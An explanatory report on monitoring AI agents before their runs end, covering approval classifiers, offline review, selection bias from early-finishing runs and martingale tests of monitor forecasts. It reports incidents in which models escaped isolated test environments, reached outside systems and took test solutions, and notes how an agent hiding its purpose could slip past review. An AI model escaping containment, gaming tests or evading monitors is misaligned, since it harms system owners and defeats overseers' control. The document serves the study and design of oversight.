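# Judging an AI agent's whole run from partial evidence that arrives in a predictable order

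## What does it mean to judge an agent's run before it ends?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions. It opens a file, runs a command or sends a message, then uses the result to choose its next action. A task can take anywhere from a handful of actions to several thousand. The people who oversee agents often want to judge the whole task before the agent finishes, because by the end the damage may be done or the money spent. They have to base that judgment on the opening part of the task, which differs in a regular way from what comes later because agents look around before they commit to a course of action, some kinds of ending come sooner than others, and serious harm usually takes preparation.

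### One run, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a shop's billing program, which sometimes charges a customer twice when the network connection drops. The agent spends its first twelve actions listing folders and reading source files. In the next five, it writes a small script that cuts the connection and uses it to confirm the double charge. It then spends ten actions editing the payment code, and twelve more running the project's tests, reading the error messages and repairing what its edits broke. It submits the patch with its fortieth action. The programmer then runs tests that the agent has never seen, and the patch passes or fails.

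A *run* is everything from the first folder listing to the submission; research papers also call it a trajectory, a rollout or an episode. A *step* is one action and what the agent observes in reply, such as the command that starts the tests and the resulting error message. The *prefix* is the part of the run seen so far. If an overseer looks in after step 12, the prefix covers 30% of the run and contains no file changes.

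The *outcome* is the final fact about the run that somebody wants to judge, here whether the patch passes the hidden tests. One run can have several outcomes. Suppose the agent finds a password for the live customer database at step 8, and at step 31, with a test still failing, uses it to delete the duplicate charges from the real records. The patch might pass every hidden test, but the run would still be harmful.

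A *monitor* is a program, often another AI model, that reads a run and scores it, for instance from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. A *stopping rule* sets the conditions for ending a run, or an evaluation made of many runs, early. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A second agent approves or denies certain risky actions, and the system stops the run after repeated denials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a milder variant. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it hands approvals back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

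### Three settings, and what mistakes cost in each

The most familiar setting is a monitor that watches for harm and decides whether to let the run continue, block an action, halt the run or call a person. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls this real-time failure detection and ties the need for it to the stakes of the agent's actions, how reversible they are and how much freedom the agent's design allows. If the monitor misses a failure, the resulting harm depends on what the agent does after the moment when an alarm could have stopped it. That harm may be very small in a test environment and large where the agent can transfer money, delete records or send messages.

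A single false alarm interrupts a job and takes a few minutes of somebody's attention, but frequent false alarms do more harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop looking closely at what they approve. A monitor that often raises false alarms will plausibly make its reviewers less careful in the same way, so that they miss real problems.

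A rule that ends runs likely to fail is meant to save computing time. Stopping the billing run after step 12 would save 28 steps. If the rule lets a failing run continue, the owner pays for the remaining steps and gets nothing. If it stops a run that would have recovered, the owner loses a working patch and the money spent on the first 12 steps, and never learns of the mistake because a stopped run has no outcome. Such a rule needs different evidence from a monitor for harm. The Codex rule about repeated denials, for example, would never fire on an agent that keeps editing the wrong file without doing anything harmful.

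In an evaluation, a developer judges a set of runs together. The developer might give an agent 500 tasks to estimate what share it can solve or how often it does something dangerous, and want to stop once the result seems clear. The partial evidence is then the finished runs plus the steps taken so far in the unfinished ones. Waiting too long wastes machine time, but the estimate can be wrong if the developer stops too early. That error affects more people than wrongly stopping a single run, because others use the estimate to choose between products or to decide whether a model is fit for release.

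### Reading a run live and reading it afterwards

Much of what companies call monitoring happens after the agent has finished acting. GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, calls this offline monitoring. Its *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement inside AI companies, in which separate models review transcripts of what agents have done and human reviewers look at whatever the models flag. A reviewer with the finished record of the billing run can use step 31 to understand step 8, but can no longer prevent step 31. GovAI therefore asks companies to publish the time lag between an attack and its detection.

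Developers' statements from 2026 describe monitors that work at several distances from an agent's action. The closest ones check an action before it runs. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) reviews each action for signs of mass deletion, data theft or malicious code, and blocks the risky ones. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that most of its subscription plans would use this mode unless the user chose otherwise.

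OpenAI's Auto-review is narrower in scope, examining only actions that would leave the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent normally works. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the coding agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that hides its purpose can submit a request that looks innocent, or do its work inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. Approving each step doesn't amount to approving the run, which can end badly even if every reviewed step was acceptable.

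Other monitors read the run while it is in progress, shortly behind the agent. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after every response it gave. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because these rates are measured against another classifier's labels, they don't account for harm that both missed.

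Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported in March that OpenAI's monitor reviewed these agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they ended. That is prompt for a short session, but too late to prevent damage in the middle of a long one. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July shows how long the warning period can be. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, spread through the company's research environment, and eventually got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained solutions to the test.

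Webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) reports that OpenAI later simulated that incident with an upgraded monitoring system, which could have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what sort of incident it was simulating, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. The system faced a real incident in September, when a model found a way onto the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began the review three minutes later. By the end of October the system covered all internal Codex traffic, along with all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable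 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the aim is to let responders intervene before incidents escalate.

The latest judgments come from searching old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. No live monitor could be this thorough, but the January incident was about seven months old by then.

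Companies combine these arrangements. OpenAI (2026) described in May how it runs Codex internally. Higher-risk actions stop for review, and when a security alert comes in, a second AI system uses logs to reconstruct what the user and the agent intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company added a new classifier in riskier training environments and separately extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. A developer's statement that it monitors its agents therefore leaves open whether the monitor had to judge a prefix or could see the whole run.

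### The average step and the ending

An overseer who has seen only the first steps of a run can ask what the average step of the whole run looks like, or how the run will end given those first steps. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

In the version of the billing run where the agent misuses the password, 39 of the 40 steps do no damage, and the verdict depends on step 31. Someone who draws ten steps at random from the finished record will get a fair idea of the average step but has only a one-in-four chance of drawing step 31. If they read only the first twelve steps instead, they have no chance of seeing it.

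Predicting how a run will end requires a different quantity, the *success probability given the prefix*, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent continued from the same prefix many times. For example, an experimenter could restore the billing project to its state after step 12 and let the agent continue a hundred times. The continuations would differ because language models choose their words partly at random. If 64 of the patches pass, the success probability at step 12 is about 64%. This probability describes the whole set of possible continuations, so a monitor that gave the observed run a 64% chance of passing made no error if that run fails.

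If the first twelve steps of a run are all harmless, the average step so far is harmless. This helps predict how the run will end only to the extent that runs that end in harm tend to start differently from runs that don't. Whether such a difference exists depends on how agents behave, and a judge can't find out by reading the twelve steps more carefully.

### Three ways to grade a monitor

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a risk score is higher for a random failed run than for a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a monitor scores five runs after step 12. Two runs that later fail have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three that later succeed have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one failed and one successful run, so the AUROC is 5/6,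 or about 0.83. The same monitor can have quite different AUROCs when runs of many tasks are mixed together (pooled AUROC) and when only runs of the same task by the same agent are compared (within-task AUROC).

If all five scores were divided by ten, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the monitor would put the riskiest run's chance of failure at 8%. AUROC doesn't measure *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated monitor gives a 70% chance of success to each of 100 prefixes, about 70 of the runs should succeed. A rule such as "stop when the chance of success falls below 10%" makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated. But a calibrated monitor can still be useless. If 60% of all runs succeed, a monitor that always outputs 60% is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

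The *false alarm rate* is the share of good runs (those that would have ended well) that the monitor flags at least once. If a monitor watches 20 good runs of 50 steps each and flags four of the 1,000 steps, each in a different run, it has wrongly flagged 0.4% of the steps but 20% of the runs. Developers often publish the smaller, per-step kind of figure. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives a false-positive rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's automatic check, measured over 10,000 single requests. The check also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. To measure the false alarm rate for whole runs, testers have to let flagged runs finish, because they can't know how a stopped run would have ended.

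Catch rates need to be read with the same care. In one test of Auto-review, OpenAI counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one of its actions, and reports a catch rate of 96.1%. That figure counts a rejection at the last step the same as one at the first.

### Why the order matters

The steps of a run arrive in a predictable order, so judging the run early is harder than a routine sampling problem. The first twelve steps of the billing run are all reading, which anyone who knows how programmers work could have predicted. Twelve steps drawn at random from the same run would show reading, editing and testing in roughly their true proportions, and a few more would make the estimate more precise.

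The central difficulty in judging an agent's run before it ends is that the evidence arrives in an order that is both predictable and tied to the outcome, much like an election-night count in which the districts that report first lean to one party. The edits and tests that separate a good patch from a bad one come late in the run. An agent has to find a password before it can misuse it, and many agents that find one never misuse it. Where successful runs finish sooner than failing ones, an evaluation that counts results as they come in will at first make the agent look better than it is. A predictable order alone does not cause these problems. If an evaluation takes its tasks in alphabetical order and the names have nothing to do with difficulty, its early pass rate is a fair estimate of the final one.

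## Why are the first steps, and the first runs to finish, not a fair sample?

A fair sample of steps is as likely to include a run's last step as its first, and a fair sample of runs doesn't favour those that end quickly. The first steps of a run leave out the last one, and an early count of results favours quick runs. How misleading this is depends on why agents act in the order they do and on whether quick runs end differently from slow ones.

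### What comes first inside a run

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built an early coding agent on GPT-4 Turbo and recorded which command it issued at each turn of the 286 runs in which it solved its task. The agent began every run by either creating a file to reproduce the bug or searching for the code responsible. From turn 5, its two most frequent commands were editing a file and running a Python script, and from turn 10 it began to submit patches. Someone who saw only the first four turns would mostly have been judging the agent's search for the bug, before it had settled on a fix.

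Part of this order is forced, because an agent can't edit a function before finding it or test a fix before writing one. The rest is habit, which differs between agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 tasks. An agent built on Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately, whatever the size of the fix, while one built on Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step 9.5. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68 on a scale from -1 to 1.

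Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could therefore flag premature editing within the first ten steps. But they found the correlation by comparing different agents, and they also found that each agent starts in much the same way on every task. An early edit may show little more than that the agent is weak, which the overseer usually knows already.

Other acts are impossible until the agent has gained access or information. In the billing run described earlier, the agent found the database password at step 8 and misused it at step 31. The first seven steps are no evidence of restraint, because the agent couldn't yet reach the customer records. The 22 steps from 9 to 30 are better evidence, because the agent could have misused the password at any of them and didn't. A monitor that treats all 30 harmless steps before the deletion as equally reassuring gives the agent credit for steps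 at which it couldn't have done this harm. The gap between access and harm can be long, as it was in OpenAI's July incident.

Decisive mistakes can still come early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed coding runs of 40 to 100 steps and estimates, at points along each run, the probability of success given the steps so far. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, or roughly step 21 in a run of typical length. In four runs, the agent lost the task within the first five steps. The agent solved each of the tasks between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the timing may differ on tasks that it nearly always or almost never solves.

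A lost run may show no explicit sign of failure. In 40 of the 47, such a sign appeared after the first edit, but in the other seven the agent failed silently, usually by submitting a patch that didn't resolve the issue. An agent that starts badly can also recover by switching to a better approach.

### Do successful runs end sooner?

Yang and colleagues summed up their agent's behaviour in 2024 as "Agents succeed quickly and fail slowly." Its successful runs had a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21, while its unsuccessful runs had a mean of 21 steps and cost $2.52. Comparing a median with a mean probably overstates the gap, because a few very long runs can pull the mean upwards.

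Their figures on budgets don't have this problem. Each run had $4 to spend, and the system automatically submitted whatever edits existed when the money ran out. The agent submitted 93.0% of its successful patches before that point, compared with 69.0% of all its patches. If both percentages apply to the full test of 2,294 tasks, about 17% of the runs that ended within budget succeeded, compared with 3% of those that ran out of money. Counting only the runs that ended within budget would therefore have overstated the success rate, which was 12.5% across all runs.

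One reason is that some tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds. In the coding setup that *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes, the agent submits a solution each turn for compilation and testing, and the run ends when a solution passes. Each failed attempt leads to another, which makes the run longer. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern for RepairAgent, which keeps trying until it finds a fix or meets a condition for early termination. Its unsuccessful runs averaged 40 rounds and its successful ones 22. Another agent in the study, AutoCodeRover, showed no such gap.

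Limits on steps and cost add to the effect, because a stuck agent runs until something stops it. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that 53% of failures by the model SWE-agent-LM-32B were associated with such limits, and that many of those runs reached the limit before the agent had changed any source code. How long such a failure lasts depends mainly on the limit the developer set.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two benchmarks and found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones. In *Libra* (2026), which studies agent training, failures were concentrated among the longest runs with the most tool calls. These comparisons mix easy and hard tasks, so they can't separate the effect of failing from the effect of task difficulty.

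Nearly every agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data attempted every task, so different agents can be compared on the same task. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. When each agent's failed runs were compared with its own successful ones, the failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs tended to be longer. They averaged 44.0 steps, compared with 39.6 for failed runs, and were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

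Both results can hold at once because run length reflects the task as well as the agent. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, where it also fails more often. On any single task, the difficulty is the same for every agent, and the more capable ones may work longer. *T1* (2026), for example, reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 49.4% to 64.0%, while its average run grew from 31.5 turns to 94.4.

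A small invented example shows the same reversal. Two agents each make ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one. Each agent's attempts at a given task all take the same amount of time, whether or not they succeed.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 30 steps, solves 9 of 10 | 60 steps, solves 5 of 10 |
| Hasty agent | 20 steps, solves 7 of 10 | 50 steps, solves 1 of 10 |

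An overseer who already knows the agent and the task learns nothing from the length of a run. For each agent, failed runs are longer on average than successful ones, at 55.0 steps against 40.7 for the careful agent and 42.5 against 23.8 for the hasty one. Within each task, however, successful runs are longer, at 25.6 steps against 22.5 on the easy task and 58.3 against 53.6 on the hard one.

Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't test whether real agents behave this way, because they had only one run for each agent on each task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, had ten attempts by the same model at each task. When they predicted failure from the length of the run so far, at checkpoints up to the tenth turn, the within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. The final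 length may still be related to the outcome, but a live monitor can't use it because the run hasn't ended.

The reversal between agents doesn't always hold either. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) used a single software task, so differences in task difficulty can't explain its results. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), against 81,510 for the median completed run. The study combined five language models with seven scaffoldings, the software that connects a model to its tools, and some combinations may both use many tokens and fail often.

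A developer who runs one agent on a mixture of tasks should therefore expect successes to be overrepresented among the first runs to finish, but failures may well be overrepresented if many agents start on the same task together.

### One hundred runs at step 20

Suppose a developer starts 100 runs together, of which 50 will succeed and 50 will fail. Thirty runs have ended by step 20, including 25 of the successes and 5 of the failures, and the other 70 are still going.

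If the developer counts only finished runs, the success rate is 25 out of 30, or 83%. This is too high because half of the successful runs have ended by step 20, but only a tenth of the failing ones have. Counting every unfinished run as a failure gives 25 out of 100, or 25%. This is too low because 25 of the 70 unfinished runs will still succeed, making the true rate 50%. The 25% figure does correctly measure how many runs succeed within 20 steps, and would be the right one to report if the agent were limited to 20 steps in actual use.

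Starting more runs doesn't correct the estimate. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, 3,000 would have ended by step 20, and the developer would still get 83%, with a narrow margin of error that makes it look trustworthy. The estimate improves as more of the runs finish. If 45 successes and 25 failures have ended by step 40, the success rate among finished runs has fallen to 64%, and it reaches 50% when the last run ends. Someone watching the figure fall might think the agent was getting worse, even though the agent hadn't changed.

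Finished runs can also understate the success rate. If failures tend to end sooner, as with an agent that often crashes soon after starting, 5 successes and 25 failures might have ended by step 20. The success rate among finished runs would then be 17%, although the true rate was still 50%. The 30 finished runs alone don't show whether their success rate is too high or too low, so correcting it requires outside knowledge of how long successes and failures usually last.

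The runs still going are also a selected group. In the original example, only 25 of those 70 runs (36%) will succeed. An overseer who applies the agent's overall 50% success rate to a run at step 20 will be too optimistic, even before reading what the agent did.

This selection also complicates tests of monitors. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed a collection of 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. Of these, 77,951 could be evaluated at turn 5, 63,657 at turn 10 and 35,554 at turn 20. A test at turn 20 therefore covers only 44% of the original runs. If a monitor does better there than at turn 5, the extra evidence may have helped, or the remaining runs may be easier to tell apart.

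To separate these explanations, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed only the 63,657 runs that reached turn 10, so every checkpoint up to then covered the same runs. Prediction still improved between turns 1 and 10, which rules out a change in the group as the cause. This analysis excludes the fifth of runs that ended sooner, so the result may not hold for them.

A monitor tested on exactly the first 25% of each run can work out the run's final length. A live monitor can't do this, because nobody knows where the 25% mark is until the run has ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor, which reached an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark but only 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of evidence. Final length alone reached 0.61. Much of the predictor's apparent skill at the 25% mark therefore came from information that no live monitor would have.

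### Short tasks and full batches

In a test suite, the tasks themselves also differ in length. Because every agent in the data of Mehtiyev and Assunção took more steps on harder tasks, a developer who starts all 500 tasks at once will tend to hear from the easy ones first. The early pass rate will then be too high even if, on each single task, successes and failures take equally long. (A suite that starts its tasks in order of difficulty has a further bias of its own.)

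The size of the error depends on how much longer the hard tasks take. It may be modest in this data set. The 55 tasks that no agent solved make up 11% of the suite and used 12.4% of the total computation, so on average each used only about 13% more than the average task. But computation is an imperfect guide to how long a run takes, since an agent may spend much of the run waiting for programs to compile or tests to finish.

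In reinforcement learning, researchers can directly measure the effect of keeping only the first results. Each training update needs a batch of finished runs, and waiting for the slowest few leaves expensive machines idle. Some systems therefore start more runs than they need, keep the first to finish and cancel the rest.

*StaleFlow* (2026) tested this with 2,176 responses for a batch of 2,048, one sixteenth more than needed. Both the average and maximum response length fell noticeably. The drop was larger when the system discarded all 16 attempts at the slowest prompts than when it discarded the slowest attempt at each prompt, because attempts at the same prompt tended to be all long or all short. The shift was large enough that *StaleFlow* left the technique out of its main experiments. The test didn't involve agents using tools, so it is better evidence that the selection rule has this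 effect than of how large the effect is for agents.

*T1* uses the same rule to train an agent on command-line tasks. The system starts about 560 runs and trains on the first 512 to finish. In one update it cancelled 48 of 561 runs, or 8.6%, and *T1* reports that the cancelled runs were concentrated in the hardest families of tasks. Starting the tasks in random order doesn't remove this bias, because runs are selected by when they finish. The trained agent's remaining failures were also concentrated on tasks that take hundreds of turns or hit the time limit, but the paper doesn't show that the cancellations caused this.

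Selecting easier material can make training look more successful than it is. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) examines a rule that is more likely to discard samples begun under older versions of the model. Late in training, rewards were higher with this rule than with ordinary training. In a separate test, the prompts that the model answered less accurately tended to have older samples, so the rule would remove harder examples more often. The higher rewards may partly reflect easier training data, much as the 83% in the tally reflects quick successes.

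Developers have begun to correct for this bias toward short runs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes discarding some of the short samples that return early, so they don't dominate the first batches. The system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) first collects finished runs, which gives the long ones time to arrive, and then draws each batch from every length range.

Training on runs as they finish needn't leave a lasting imbalance between tasks. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), finished groups of runs join a queue for training while others continue. Tasks that finish quickly or fail immediately could have taken up a larger share of the training, but in two training runs the number of times each task was used stayed within two of the median. These counts don't show whether the first batches contained too many short runs.

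## Can evidence mislead if its order is known in advance?

A forecaster that knows the billing agent opens every run with twelve reading steps has no reason to change its forecast during those steps. Timing can also be evidence. In the earlier example of 100 runs, a forecaster that learns only that a run is still going at step 20 should lower its estimate of the run's chance of success from 50% to 36%.

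In both cases the forecaster estimates what share of runs with this prefix succeed, and a correct estimate already accounts for the order of events. The forecast can still be wrong about a single run, but it can't be too high or too low on average in a way that someone could have predicted from the prefix.

### Why the average forecast stays put

Let Y be the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let q_t be the probability of success given the prefix after step t, with q_0 the probability before the first step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat q_t as what a truthful forecaster should report at each step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets the same target for agents that state their own confidence. That paper uses q_t rather than the chance that the current step is correct, because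 a long task has many good routes and several actions may be right at any one step.

Suppose a run starts with a 50% chance of success, and the agent soon runs a quick test that has a 60% chance of passing. A pass raises the chance of success to 70%, and a fail lowers it to 20%. Out of 100 such runs, 60 pass the test and 42 of those succeed, while 40 fail it and 8 of those succeed. That makes 50 successes, as expected at the start, and the average forecast after the test is also 50% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%).

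The same holds for any numbers, by the law of total expectation: an overall average equals the average of the group averages, with each group weighted by its size. Take all runs that share a prefix and sort them into groups by what happens at the next step. The present value q_t is the success rate of all these runs together, and the next value is the success rate of whichever group the run falls into. The expected next value therefore equals the present one:

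E[q_{t+1} | prefix up to step t] = q_t

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. If the quick test led to 70% or 40% instead, the expected forecast after it would be 58%, so the forecaster should already be at 58% before the test. E-processes, the running measures of evidence that an overseer can check at every step, rely on the same property.

The average has to cover all the runs that share the prefix. Among the 50 runs that will succeed, the average forecast after the test is 62%, and among the 50 that will fail it is 38%. A chart of successful runs alone will show rising forecasts even if the forecaster is perfect. Dropping finished runs also breaks the property. In the example of 100 runs, the 70 still going at step 20 average 36%. Including the 25 finished successes at 100% and the 5 finished failures at 0% brings the average back to 50%.

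### When a sign should change nothing

Bayes' rule gives the size of each revision in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The new odds are the old odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how common the sign is among runs that will succeed, divided by how common it is among runs that will fail. In the example, 42 of the 50 successful runs pass the quick test (84%), as do 18 of the 50 failing ones (36%). The ratio is 84/36, or about 2.33, so even odds become 2.33 to 1, a 70% chance of success.

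If every run opens with twelve reading steps, each of those steps has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a forecaster who starts at a 50% chance of success should stay there. Reading can be evidence later in the run, however. Suppose that by step 30, a fifth of the successful runs and two fifths of the failing ones have still done nothing but read. The likelihood ratio for such a run is 0.5, so the forecast should fall to 33%.

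A monitor goes wrong if it accounts for how common an act is across whole runs but not for when the act usually happens. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and every run opens with the same twelve reading steps. Reading makes up 30% of the steps in successful runs and 45% in failing ones. A monitor that treats each reading step as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30/45 will multiply the odds of success by two thirds twelve times. By step 12 it will put the chance of success below 1% in every run, although the actual chance is still 50%.

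### A predictable drift is an error

After a few runs, an observer can predict that this monitor's forecast will fall during the first twelve steps. The true probability of success doesn't predictably rise or fall, so some of the forecasts must be wrong.

The drift also measures the error. The average change between two steps equals the average error of the later forecasts minus that of the earlier ones. If the later forecasts are right on average, the drift is the earlier error with its sign reversed. The outcomes can serve as the later forecasts. They average 50% here, so the monitor's forecasts at step 12 were about 49 points too low on average. Without outcomes, a constant error can go unnoticed. A monitor that is 10 points too high at every step shows no drift until the results come in.

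Economists have long tested forecasts by checking whether successive revisions are correlated. They shouldn't be if each forecast uses all the information available at the time, because a forecaster who expects to raise a number tomorrow should raise it today. Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts. Fuhrer's *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence* later found that professional forecasters and households revise too little when new information arrives.

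Nordhaus wrote that good forecasts "appear jagged because they incorporate all news quickly." If a monitor's suspicion score tends to climb smoothly over many steps, the monitor may be updating too slowly after a single revealing step.

Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, applied the idea to probabilities of a single event and pointed out that the test needs no outcomes. The test is therefore useful for monitors of harm, since confirmed cases are rare and often take long to establish. Regnier also shows why checking each step separately isn't enough. In an invented example, two forecasting systems each issue an early and a late forecast. At each stage, both systems are calibrated and have identical scores. But in one system the late forecast averages 44% after an early forecast of 60%, and 47% after an early forecast of 40%. The late forecast lacks information that the early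 one contained, and using both reduces the mean squared error from 0.160 to 0.149.

A large revision can reflect new information rather than an error in the earlier estimate. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, studied how the US government revised its estimates of growth in gross national product between 1976 and 1982. If an early estimate is the true figure plus a measurement error ("noise"), unusually high estimates will tend to come down later. If it is the best forecast available at the time, revisions reflect new information ("news") and nobody can predict them from the estimate. Measurement error also makes early estimates vary more than the final figures, while good forecasts vary less.

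The revisions were large but mostly unpredictable. For growth before adjusting for inflation, the standard deviation of the change from the first estimate to the last was 3.1 percentage points. The standard deviation of the estimates themselves rose from 4.0 to 5.7 points, as it should if the revisions are news. One small revision, between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter, was predictable. Mankiw and Shapiro caution that the sample was small, so their tests could have missed other patterns. They contrast these estimates with early data on the money supply, which behaved more like noise.

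A developer can check a monitor the same way. If high early scores regularly fall and low ones regularly rise, the scores contain noise, and moving them toward the average success rate will improve them. Good forecasts spread out during a run. In the example, every forecast is 50% at the start, 70% or 20% after the test, and 100% or 0% at the end.

### How much should a forecast move?

The martingale property also fixes the average amount of movement. Let q be the present success probability and r the next one. Since the expected value of r is q,

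E[(r - q)²] = E[r²] - 2q·E[r] + q² = E[r²] - q²

Each expected squared revision is therefore the expected rise in the square of the probability. Adding up these rises over a whole run cancels every term except the first and last. Once the outcome is known, the last probability is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and the expected value of both is q_0. The expected squared revisions therefore add up to q_0 - q_0², or q_0(1 - q_0).

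In the example, the test raises the forecast from 50% to 70% with probability 0.6 and lowers it to 20% with probability 0.4, so the expected squared revision at the test is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. The expected squared revision for the final move to 1 or 0 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 from 70% and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from 20%, which gives a weighted average of 0.19. The two stages add up to 0.06 + 0.19 = 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5.

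The order of the evidence determines when the movement happens but doesn't change the expected total. If the early steps reveal nothing, all of the expected 0.25 comes later.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) built a test on this identity in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They define uncertainty as q(1 - q) and show that, between any two points in time, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. The test therefore works on forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown. Too much movement suggests that forecasters overreact to new evidence or neglect what they already knew, while too little suggests the opposite.

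Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

A single run can expose an erratic monitor. If a correct forecaster starts at 50%, the sum of its squared revisions can reach 5 or more in at most 5% of runs, because the average sum across runs cannot exceed 0.25. A monitor that swings between 30% and 70% passes that limit after 32 swings. Augenblick and Rabin use a longer proof to lower the limit to about 2.07, which the same monitor would exceed after 13 swings.

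Steady, gradual change in one run proves much less. For example, if a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day, each quiet day raises his chances slightly, and a gaffe would end them at once. Similarly, if an agent can ruin its task at any step, a slow rise in its success probability may be right. The test also can't detect bias in revisions that start from 50%, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are always equal there. It would miss a monitor that jumped from 50% to 75% every time, although averaging the revisions would reveal the fault.

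Many monitors are language models, which tend to revise their beliefs in predictable ways. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) compared models' views before and after reasoning about forecasting questions, moral and political opinions, and reviews of academic papers. In many of the settings tested, a model's starting view predicted how that view would change, and models tended to become more confident in what they already believed. Where the answers were known, models with a stronger tendency to do this were less accurate.

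Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite error. Five leading models chose experiments and received new results each round, and all of them overreacted to the data. The analysis first had to correct for noise in measuring the models' beliefs, because that noise makes even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. If one measurement is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, which looks like a change in belief.

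Akke and colleagues note that earlier studies found entrenchment when models had strong prior knowledge but no new data. A monitor that receives a new step every few seconds is closer to their own setting, so it may be more likely to overreact than to become entrenched. Neither study tested monitors of agents.

### Scoring the whole sequence

Revision tests can reveal a fault, but they can't show which monitor is best. One that reports the average success rate at every step never revises its forecast, and so it passes them all. Raghu and colleagues therefore propose the *Trajectory Proper Score*, which compares every forecast in a completed run with the outcome:

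TPS = w_1 S(F_1, Y) + w_2 S(F_2, Y) + ... + w_T S(F_T, Y)

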